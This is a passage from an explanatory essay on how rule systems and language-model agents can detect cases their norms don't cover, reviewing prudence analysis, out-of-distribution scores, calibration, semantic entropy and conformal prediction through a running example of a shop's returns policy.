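On the thyroid data, the rules gave the wrong answer in only 2.8% of cases, even though the rule base started empty. Undetected errors were rare as much because the rules made few errors as because the warnings caught most of them, 92% in the first run and 86% in the second. The program also warned needlessly in about 15% of cases, so roughly six in seven warnings were false alarms. Even so, an expert who looked only at flagged cases would have checked fewer than one case in five. Needless warnings occurred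 in 7% of cases in chess and 14% in tic-tac-toe.

Compton and colleagues write that checking 17% to 18% of the thyroid cases gives a reliability of 99.8%. That figure seems to come from the run in which the simulated expert corrected every error, including those without a warning, which a real expert could do only by checking every case. In the second run, the expert corrected only errors that came with a warning, and the reliability was 99.6%. Half of the misses in that run occurred because an earlier miss had gone unnoticed, so nobody had added the exception that would have corrected the faulty rule.

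The simulated expert may also have made the method look worse than it is. A human expert working on a similar thyroid system had no misses, and Compton and colleagues attributed this to better rules, since fragments of machine-learned rules often make little sense by themselves. In another respect, the simulation favors the method, because a simulated expert gives the hundredth false alarm as much attention as the first.

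### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Nearly all of the 47 errors that the thyroid system missed in the first run concerned patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result doesn't change a diagnosis of "normal", but several together may. By the time a patient with several arrived, each slightly raised value had already occurred in some earlier patient covered by the rule for "normal", so all of the new patient's results fell within the stored ranges.

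The method checks each property separately, which assumes that the properties are independent. Tic-tac-toe severely violates this assumption because its nine properties are the nine squares, and the meaning of an X in the corner depends on what is in the other squares. In hindsight, Compton and colleagues thought both games were poor choices for a test, and they were surprised that the results were as good as they were.

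The hard case for the shop is the coat that a customer wore to a wedding. Earlier cases accepted under Norm 1 include formal coats, goods delivered on a Thursday, goods returned on a Monday, and goods from customers with four previous returns. A coat that combines all these features might make an experienced shop assistant suspicious, but none of its values is new.

Storing values for each conclusion rather than each rule path makes this weakness much worse, because several paths can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the engine tests norm 3 before norm 2 and has already used norm 3 to refuse a box of chocolates that the courier crushed. If the shop keeps one reference set for everything it refuses, "arrived damaged: yes" is now familiar, and the first broken kettle passes without a warning. If it keeps a separate set for norm 2, the kettle still triggers a warning. On the thyroid data,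 pooling the values raised the share of missed errors from 8% to 52%.

One way Compton and colleagues proposed to catch unusual combinations was for the program to keep a table for each pair of properties and warn when a case falls in an empty cell. They guessed that pairs would be enough for pathology, where experts' rules had only one or two conditions on average, but that tic-tac-toe would need triples, since three squares make a line. With 32 properties, there would be 496 tables for pairs and 4,960 for triples. Measurements such as hormone levels would need further work, because what matters may be the ratio or difference between two of them.

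The other proposal was to keep every distinct case that each rule had decided, and warn about any case that didn't match one of them. This is simpler to manage, but the researchers expected many needless warnings, at least at first. When cases have enough properties, almost every one is a new combination of values.

The expert in the early study had found that he could dismiss most needless warnings on obvious grounds. For example, a high level of the hormone TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, and the higher the level, the worse the condition. A patient with the highest level yet recorded is therefore unusual, but the diagnosis is not in doubt. The researchers proposed a second set of ripple-down rules in which the expert could record such judgements, so that the program would withdraw the warning. In the shop, such a rule might cancel the warning for the first customer to return a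 lamp on the day it arrives, since norm 1 plainly allows early returns. A bad rule in the second set would hide a real problem, so the researchers wanted these rules to have reference sets too, which would restore the warning if anything else about the case was unusual. They had not tested any of this when they wrote the paper.

They did collect "credentials", which recorded how many cases each rule had decided and how often an expert had needed to correct it. A user can then tell a rule that has decided thousands of cases without correction from one written yesterday. Credentials help somewhat in deciding how far to trust a rule in general, but they don't protect against Reason's first exceptions.

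### Neural networks and outlier detectors

One line of later research examined the rules themselves, on the theory that an odd combination of rules is a sign of trouble. In *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, Dazeley and Kang (2004) reported that their system could potentially predict almost every error and rarely warn about a correct conclusion. They called the study preliminary, and it used a simulated expert and randomly generated data, so it shows little about real cases. Their later paper, *Detecting the knowledge boundary with prudence analysis*, described an approach that analyses the structure of the knowledge instead of comparing cases with stored ones, and reported that it compared well with earlier systems.

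*RM and RDM, a Preliminary Evaluation of Two Prudent RDR Techniques* (Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley, 2012) describes the system, called RM. It uses a version of ripple-down rules in which several rules can decide different aspects of one case. For each case, the program writes a 1 for every final rule that fired and a 0 for every one that did not, and feeds this string to a small neural network. The network learns which classification usually goes with each pattern, and the program warns if the network and the rules disagree. When an expert adds a rule, the network gains an input, with new connections that give it a starting weight without erasing what the network has learned.

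This is a kind of second opinion, but it depends entirely on the rules. With the shop's three norms, the network would receive the same input, 1, 0, 0, for the piano and the unopened lamp, so it could not tell them apart. It could detect the unopened cheese, which triggers norms 1 and 3 together. With hundreds of rules the patterns carry far more information, but the network still receives nothing about a property that affects no rule.

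The other approach kept the stored values but tested more carefully for unusual ones. RDM, the rival system in Maruatona and colleagues' comparison, stores a minimum and a maximum for each numerical property and widens that range after a false alarm. For categories, such as the type of carrier, it stores the values it has seen, calculates a ratio for the current one, and raises a flag only if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

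Maruatona and colleagues tested both systems with a simulated expert on three small public datasets, which covered irises, cars and people's physical actions. RM has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the network adjusts to a new rule, and they tried two values of it on the physical actions dataset.

| Data | System | Errors with a warning | Correct verdicts with a needless warning |
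|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | RM | 4 of 4 | 0 of 142 |
| Irises | RDM | 4 of 4 | 7 of 142 |
| Cars | RM | 115 of 167 | 73 of 121 |
| Cars | RDM | 160 of 163 | 23 of 125 |
| Physical actions | RM, setting 0.01 | 146 of 153 | 89 of 97 |
| Physical actions | RM, setting 0.9 | 119 of 153 | 50 of 97 |
| Physical actions | RDM | 160 of 181 | 40 of 69 |

Neither system was better throughout. RDM did much better on the cars, where every property is a category. On the physical actions, RM with the low setting caught 95% of the errors, but it did so by warning about 235 of the 250 cases, which is hardly different from checking them all. The higher setting gave fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

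The paper's counts are more useful than its summary scores. Maruatona and colleagues define a system's prudence as its rate of correct warnings minus its rate of incorrect ones. For RDM on the cars, the counts give a prudence of about 90%, but the paper reports 42%. Comparison with the thyroid study is also limited, because more than half of the car and physical-action cases called for a warning, against 2.8% of the thyroid cases. These results describe rule bases in their first weeks, when a program that always warned would be right more than half the time.

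Because the two approaches use different evidence, later work combined them. *Evaluating accuracy in prudence analysis for cyber security* (Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that uses both property values and rule structure. *Rapid anomaly detection using integrated prudence analysis (IPA)* (Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues, 2018) then reported that, on public datasets, the combination was more accurate on balance than either approach alone. Part of the motivation came from banking, where *Prudent fraud detection in internet banking* (Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley, 2012) had criticized commercial fraud detection for using rule bases that cannot detect when a new pattern of fraud is beyond their knowledge.

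### Use outside research

Ripple-down rules were a commercial success. Richards reports that by 2009 Labwizard had processed about 30 million patient reports for 14 pathology laboratories, and that its experts needed about a minute to add a rule, however large the rule base had grown. Tesco's online grocery business used the same technique for hundreds of thousands of business rules. Richards describes warnings about unfamiliar cases as part of the research, and her list of commercial systems doesn't mention them. The 2017 and 2018 papers are also research, so the warning method belongs to the history of expert systems, and it is uncertain whether any system in service today uses it.

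One obstacle is that the method fits ripple-down rules much better than ordinary rule bases. In an ordinary expert system, rules use the conclusions of other rules, and several rules may lead to the same intermediate conclusion. Cases that reached it for different reasons share a reference set. Compton and colleagues expected this to cost the system much of its sensitivity, as happened in their own system when they stored values for each conclusion. Routine maintenance also changes which cases reach which rule, so the stored values gradually stop describing the cases the rule now handles.

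An agent that reads its policy as prose has no rule path. The shop would have to make the language model name the norm that decided each return, and fill in the same fields every time, to keep a reference set for norm 1. If the model cited norm 1 for the piano on Monday and "our general returns policy" on Tuesday, the two cases would end up in different sets. The shop would also need somebody to answer the warnings, because in every version of the method the program learns from a person who knows whether the verdict was right.

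## Out-of-distribution detection and what it can say about norms

Prudence analysis compares named fields, so it doesn't suit an agent that reads each request as prose. Machine-learning researchers measure unfamiliarity in a way that also works on text and images. They too start from a reference set, in this case whole inputs that count as familiar, and compute a number for how much each new input differs from that set. If the number passes a threshold, the program flags the input as out-of-distribution, meaning it probably came from a different source from the reference set.

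The term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2016, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but the idea is older. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop proposed a measure of novelty for neural networks and tried it on a network that monitored oil flowing through pipelines. He considered novel inputs an important potential source of errors once a network was in routine use.

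### Three scores

Suppose the shop trains a neural network to sort returns messages by the norm that decides them. For each message x, the network computes one number per norm, f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x). These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a better match. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The paper that introduced the term, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), used the largest of these probabilities as the score:

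MSP(x) = max_k p(k | x)

A low maximum softmax probability marks an input as unfamiliar. The classifier already computes this score. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against taking it at face value, since a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%. The score worked as a detector only because real digits usually received even higher probabilities.

Suppose the message about the unopened lamp has logits 9, 2 and 1, and a message asking the shop to mend a bicycle has logits 4, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and in both messages the top logit leads the others by 7 and 8. Both messages therefore score 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.9988. The network's match for the bicycle message was much weaker, but the softmax score does not reflect this.

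The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The lamp's energy is −9.00 and the bicycle's is −4.00, and higher energy means a less familiar input. (The full formula also has a scaling parameter, set to 1 here.) Liu and colleagues show the same effect with two real images. A network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave a familiar picture a softmax score of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

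Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took a different route and measured distance. Just before the logits, a network computes a longer list of numbers, its features h(x). For each class c, Lee and colleagues take the mean μ_c of the features over the training examples. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

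M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

An example with two features shows what the covariance adds. Suppose the weight and postage of accepted returns have a correlation of 0.9, because heavy parcels cost more to send. If a parcel's weight is *a* standard deviations above the mean and its postage is *b* standard deviations above the mean, its squared distance is (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. A parcel one standard deviation above the mean in both scores 0.2 / 0.19, or about 1. A parcel one standard deviation above the mean in weight and one below it in postage scores 3.8 / 0.19, or 20. Prudence analysis would pass both parcels, since each value on its own is ordinary. The covariance matrix only describes pairs of features, so it can still miss a suspicious combination of three.

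### Two measures of a detector

Researchers usually report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The other metric is the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. The researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of foreign inputs that also pass. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing gives 95%. The name can be confusing because this literature treats "familiar", rather than a flag, as the positive result, so a false positive is a foreign input that the detector fails to flag.

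A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. In one test that Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) report in *AP-OOD*, the Mahalanobis score correctly ranked 86% of pairs of one familiar and one foreign text. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, it also accepted 64% of foreign ones.

### What recent evaluations find

Early results on images were encouraging. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, and the energy score reduced the average across six out-of-distribution image collections from 51% to 33%. More recent evaluations have been less favorable. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Scores based on the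 logits, including maximum softmax probability and energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

They also tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. On two sets of sentence pairs from other sources, FPR95 was over 95% and over 92%, about what guessing would give. One of these sets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so failing to flag its pairs may do little harm.

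Hofmann and colleagues got much better results on text by changing how the score combines words. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Earlier work averaged these lists over the whole text and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the average, which can hide an odd passage. In their toy example, every familiar text has one word near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every foreign text has words near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages lie close to (0, 0), so the distances cannot separate the two kinds of text. Their method instead learns several weighted averages, in which a few informative words can count for most of the score.

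They tested it on a model trained to summarize BBC news, with four other kinds of text as foreign inputs.

| Foreign texts | Mahalanobis on the plain average, FPR95 | Hofmann and colleagues' method, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 92% | 13% |
| Newsroom (news from many publishers) | 64% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 2% | 0% |
| Chat conversations | 0.2% | 0% |

The older score was already nearly perfect on Reddit posts and chats, but close to useless on news from another publisher. Requests to a shop are much closer to the news case, because a return the norms don't cover reads much like one they do. A customer may bury the words "the spout was already snapped" in a long, polite message, and a plain average would dilute them. The new method was less successful in English-to-French translation, where it reduced the average FPR95 only from 77% to 70%.

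Another line of work applies these scores to the model's own output. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of a next word as a classification, so the logits and features are available at every step. They report strong accuracy at detecting false statements in reasoning tasks. Their method tests for errors rather than novelty, and a model can apply norm 2 to the kettle without making a reasoning error.

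The benchmarks themselves are open to doubt. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) found that scores that all worked for detecting new classes of object were inconsistent on other kinds of change. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain to the identity of the datasets. This is a risk when researchers use a different dataset to represent unfamiliar inputs, because a detector can do well by recognizing how that dataset was compiled.

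### Three theoretical objections

Training a model to estimate how probable each input is and flagging the improbable ones avoids the need for a classifier, but it can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained such a model on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so it rated the house numbers as more likely than the kind of pictures it was trained on. Two other types of model behaved the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the location and variance of the data, which have little to do with what a picture shows.

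Something similar can happen with text. Hofmann and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how improbable an output is under the model that produced it. For CNN and Daily Mail articles given to the BBC summarizer, perplexity had an AUROC of 42%, worse than chance. They mention that such a summarizer often responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that may well have high probability under a news model.

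One method, described in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), takes the ratio of the probabilities a language model assigns to a text before and after further training on familiar data. A generic sentence like "I would like to return this, thank you" is probable under both versions, so the ratio stays near 1 and the sentence's high probability alone no longer makes it look familiar.

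The second objection is that familiar examples alone may not be enough to learn a reliable detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and the longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector approaches the best possible one as its training data grow. Training uses no foreign inputs, so it produces the same detector whichever foreign inputs turn up later. If some of those inputs look just like familiar ones, the best threshold depends on which ones turn up, and no single detector can be right for all of them. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails in this general setting, and that under certain conditions it can fail even when familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap. The shop's inputs overlap if its form doesn't record who broke the kettle, because damage by the customer and damage by the courier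 then produce identical entries.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. For a common type of neural network, when the groups do not overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a form made up of tick-boxes. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of the pessimism comes from demanding uniform learnability, which requires the same amount of data to be enough for every situation. If the amount may vary with the situation, several of the negative results become positive. This helps a shop that can wait for more data, but it doesn't remove the overlap in the form.

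Li and colleagues make the third objection, that the popular scores measure the wrong thing. Logit scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which of its classes an input belongs to. A photograph of two familiar objects makes it uncertain, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have some feature that separates the two. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, but a network learns only the features its training task requires. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs.

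They extend the argument to probability models with a small example. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and foreign values follow one of the same width around 2. A model that describes the familiar values perfectly treats −2 and 2 as equally odd, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the peak far to the left rates larger values as less familiar, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The less accurate model detects foreign values better because its peak happens to be on the opposite side from them, which nobody could have known from the familiar values.

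The objection is strongest for near misses, and the results on Reddit posts and chats show that a misdirected score can still be useful when the difference is large. Li and colleagues accept that training on more varied data generally helps. But even the largest image model they tested had more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.

### Novelty and coverage

Even a perfect novelty detector, one that flagged every case unlike the shop's past returns and no others, would make two kinds of mistake, because novelty and coverage are different properties.

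| | The norms cover the case | The norms do not cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The unopened lamp on day 12. The detector passes it, correctly. | The kettle that arrives broken, as one does every week. The detector passes it: a miss. |
| **Novel** | The first lamp that a customer paid for in Swiss francs. The detector flags it: a false alarm. | The first request from the daughter of a customer who has died. The detector flags it, correctly. |

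Norm 1 doesn't mention currency and doesn't need to, so the lamp bought in francs is as easy to decide as any other. The kettle is familiar only because the shop has already refused many like it.

In an invented month with 1,000 returns, 940 are familiar and covered, 30 are novel but covered, 25 are familiar but not covered, and 5 are both novel and not covered. A perfect novelty detector flags 35 returns, only 5 of which are uncovered, and misses the other 25 uncovered returns. Its AUROC is 100% for novelty but only 57% for coverage. Improving the novelty score further can't help, because most of the uncovered returns are familiar.

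Novelty is still evidence that the norms do not cover a case. In the same month, 14% of the novel returns were uncovered, compared with 2.6% of the familiar ones. Some link like this is likely in practice, because people write norms with ordinary cases in mind. A flag is therefore a fair reason to look at a case, but a poor basis for conclusions about it.

Machine-learning researchers, who face a similar problem, distinguish covariate shift, in which inputs change but the right answers do not, from semantic shift, in which new inputs fit none of the known answers. The Swiss francs resemble the former and the daughter's request the latter. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most of the field aims to detect semantic shift. Li and colleagues add that under mild covariate shift many users would rather have the model handle the input than flag it, and the shop would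 surely prefer the same for francs. Neither term applies to the kettle case, which involves no shift.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should look for a model's errors rather than for novelty. It defines a model's scope as all inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside that scope. The definition is easy to apply to norms. If f(x) is the verdict the norms give and Ω(x) is the verdict the shop would stand by after thinking about the case, the scope is the set of covered cases. But Ω is harder to obtain for norms. Image researchers can pay people to label photographs, while the shop knows Ω(x) only for cases it has already thought about.

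### Choosing the reference set

The discussion so far assumes that the shop's past returns are the reference set. A neural network's training data can serve as its reference set, but a norm base has only its written text. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* leaves the definition of the familiar distribution to the application, and *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes that evaluations usually fix the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases in advance. The shop has to draw that boundary itself, and its choice determines what a flag means.

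If the agent is a language model, the most readily available reference distribution is its own training data. That data covers a huge range of ordinary writing, presumably including broken kettles, bereavements and unwanted pianos, so almost no request would look out-of-distribution. A flag would suggest that the model may handle the text unreliably, but it would be little evidence about whether the shop's three norms cover the request, because those norms probably weren't in the training data.

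Past cases decided under each norm come closer. Lee and colleagues' score suits them well, because each norm can be a class with its own mean. When the shop adds a norm, it computes a mean for that norm's cases and updates the shared covariance, without retraining the network. Sharing the covariance also helps with norms that have few cases, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer cases than features is not invertible. But past cases include past mistakes. Every wrongly refused kettle moves the mean for norm 2 a little closer to broken kettles. The shop could admit only cases that someone has reviewed, as prudence analysis does, but then it relies on the reviewer to notice mistakes.

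The third candidate for the reference set is the drafters' own examples. When the shop writes norm 2, it could also list twenty returns it means to refuse, such as a scorched pan, a stained shirt and a book with notes in the margins. All twenty would probably be things that customers had damaged, even if nobody had thought about couriers, so the examples would reflect an assumption that the drafters hadn't noticed. Because this reference set doesn't grow with each refusal, the broken kettle would be as novel in the fiftieth week as in the first. It therefore moves to the other row of the table, where the detector can find it.

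Twenty examples make a narrow reference set, so false alarms would be common. The Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to features that vary a lot within the reference set, so the drafters might reduce false alarms by varying everything that shouldn't matter, such as the currency, the colour and the carrier. This is an inference from the formula, and none of the evaluations above tested it on norms.

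The drafters could also write examples of cases their norms do not cover, and train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained an image classifier this way to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A shop that used broken kettles as its examples of uncovered cases could expect its agent to recognize a cracked teapot as uncovered too, but would have less reason to expect it to notice the daughter's request.

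The features may also be a problem for the shop. If the network learned to sort messages by type of goods, messages about a kettle the customer dropped and one the courier dropped may have nearly the same features, like the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. In that case, no choice of examples would separate them.

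## Uncertainty estimates and whether a norm applies

Besides scoring how novel a case is, an agent can estimate its confidence in its verdict, for example 98% that the shop should refuse a return, and hand the case to a person whenever that confidence is low. How well this works depends on whether the estimate measures confidence that norm 2 forbids the return or confidence that norm 2 should decide the case.

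### Two doubts behind one number

A norm is applicable when it is the right one for the case. Deduction is the step from the norm and the facts to a verdict. An agent can be wrong about either, so the chance that its verdict is right has two parts:

P(right) = P(A) × P(right | A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(right | not A)

Here A means that the norm applies, and the vertical bar means "given that". The kettle that arrived broken is plainly not in original condition, so the agent is 98% confident that a refusal follows from norm 2. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shop would want norm 2 to decide such a case. If norm 2 doesn't apply, suppose there is still a 10% chance that refusing is right for another reason, perhaps because the shop wants customers to claim from the courier. The probability that refusing is right is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 63%.

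An agent that considers only the deduction reports 98% confidence. If the shop sends every verdict below 90% to a manager, the agent refuses the kettle without asking anyone, even though the refusal has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Rechecking the deduction would help little, because even certainty that the refusal follows from norm 2 would raise the total confidence only to 64%. Evidence that made norm 2 90% likely to apply would raise it to 89%.

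A vague word such as "delivery" can lower an agent's confidence in its deduction, because an agent that sees both readings can't tell which verdict follows. Silence and misfire affect whether a norm applies. If an agent adds an "only" to norm 1 and therefore refuses the lamp on day 40, its deduction is valid, but the shop never wrote the norm it used.

### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An agent that claims 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

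An agent can be well calibrated and still fail to detect when a norm does not apply. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 returns in a year under norm 2. Customers had damaged 980 of the items, and the other 20 arrived broken. The shop would stand by only the first 980 refusals. If the agent reports 98% confidence in each refusal, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which 20 refusals were wrong. An agent that reported 100% for the 980 and 0% for the 20 would be equally well calibrated and would identify every wrong refusal. This difference is called resolution.

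The Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both qualities. It is 0.0196 for the first agent and 0 for the second. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns against attributing a better Brier score to calibration alone. It also treats learning an informative score, calibrating it and choosing a threshold as separate operations. Only learning an informative score can help with the kettle. Calibration replaces each number with a more accurate one, so if scorched pans and broken kettles both start at 98%, they will still share a number afterwards.

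Calibration is fairly easy to fix when confidence estimates already have resolution. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models state in words with a calibrated figure derived from their internal probabilities. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for the calibrated figure. The paper then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed rate of right answers, which cut the error of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032. Stated confidence and the internally derived figure each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, and each added information the other lacked.

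The shop could fit such a curve for deductions fairly easily by having someone check a few hundred verdicts against the text. Fitting one for applicability would be much slower, because someone with the authority to do so would have to decide whether the shop stands by each past refusal.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and aleatoric uncertainty from randomness in the world. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) observe in *AbstentionBench* that these notions work well for classifiers but are harder to apply to language models that face open-ended questions. They also fit norms imperfectly, since nothing about the word "delivery" is random. The useful division for norms is between gaps of knowledge and gaps of recognition.

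Suppose the agent is 50% sure about each of two returns. One is a box called "Alpine Selection", and the agent doesn't know whether it contains chocolates or soap. The other is the neighbour's parcel on day 35, where the shop has to decide what "delivery" means. A program that uses only the 50% figure can't choose between looking something up and asking for a ruling.

It is also unclear what calibration would mean for the parcel, since there is no right answer until the shop decides. The 50% can still be a forecast of how the shop would rule. If its managers would split evenly, 50% is the best forecast anyone can make, and a more capable model should not be more confident. High confidence would then suggest that the model had settled on one reading without noticing the other.

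*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related distinction between problems that are unanswerable in themselves and questions that a particular model can't answer because it lacks a fact. The second kind is harder for test designers because the right time to abstain differs from model to model. Norms are easier to test than facts in this respect, since every model is given the same three norms. The paper also distinguishes abstaining from refusing under a policy. A shop agent that tells a customer "no" has given a verdict rather than abstained, and it may have been far too sure of that verdict.

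### Getting a number out of a language model

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the model, either for a percentage or for whether its own answer is true. In the second method, called P(True), the program reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Both methods take little compute, but the wording of the question determines which uncertainty they measure. "Is it true that norm 2 forbids this return?" is likely to produce a figure near 98%. "Would the shop want norm 2 to decide this return?" at least addresses whether norm 2 applies, though the model may have little information about what the shop wants.

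Another source is the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product penalizes long answers and mixes doubt about the verdict with doubt about the phrasing. Suppose a model would refuse the kettle in one of three wordings, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, and the entropy over the wordings is 1.56 bits, even though the model is certain to refuse. If the company that runs a model doesn't reveal its token probabilities, people sometimes use those of another model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this measures the other model's uncertainty about the text.

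#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy excludes uncertainty about phrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program samples ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a language model or a smaller specialized program judges that each entails the other. The program then calculates the entropy over the groups. The three wordings above mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is 0.

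Semantic entropy targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, on one try and G12D on another. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

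Other tests have had less favorable results. On six sets of questions, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.74 for a score it labels "Semantic", 0.50 to 0.61 for P(True), and 0.68 to 0.83 for its own method. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the models and questions, so anyone using them would have to measure them on their own cases.

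Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British television service had launched, it gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others. The program put these in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. Answers about norms would cause the same problem. "We can't take the kettle back" and "We can't take the kettle back, but the courier may compensate you" give the same verdict, but only the second entails the first, so the program would put them in separate groups. Asking the model to choose from a fixed list of verdicts avoids this.

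A larger problem is that the method can't detect an error the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit, and Farquhar repeated it when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." As with a panel, ten samples that all refuse the kettle would give an entropy of 0, because every sample assumes that norm 2 applies. The agent could instead sample answers to a different question, such as which norm, if any, should decide the return, and why. Those answers could vary more, but none of the experiments above tried this.

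#### Signals inside the model

Sampling ten answers per request is slow and takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the compute with a more efficient statistical estimate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling by training a simple linear classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a norm applies. It identifies components inside a model that influence whether it answers or abstains, and feeds their activity to a small neural network that outputs the probability that the question is answerable. The program abstains if this probability falls below a threshold. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but often fail to express this in their answers. If the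 same is true of norms, a shop might learn more from a model's internal state than from its stated confidence. That is a guess, because both papers studied questions rather than norms. The shop would also have to train its classifier on cases it had already marked as uncovered.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a bad one, into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should consult a person. In one example, a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

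KnowNo first has a language model write up to four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the program records the probability of each one. Because every answer is now a single token, length and phrasing no longer distort the numbers. Calibration works as follows:

1. Collect N past situations and mark the right option in each.
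2. For each situation, calculate κ = 1 − f, where f is the probability that the model gave to the right option.
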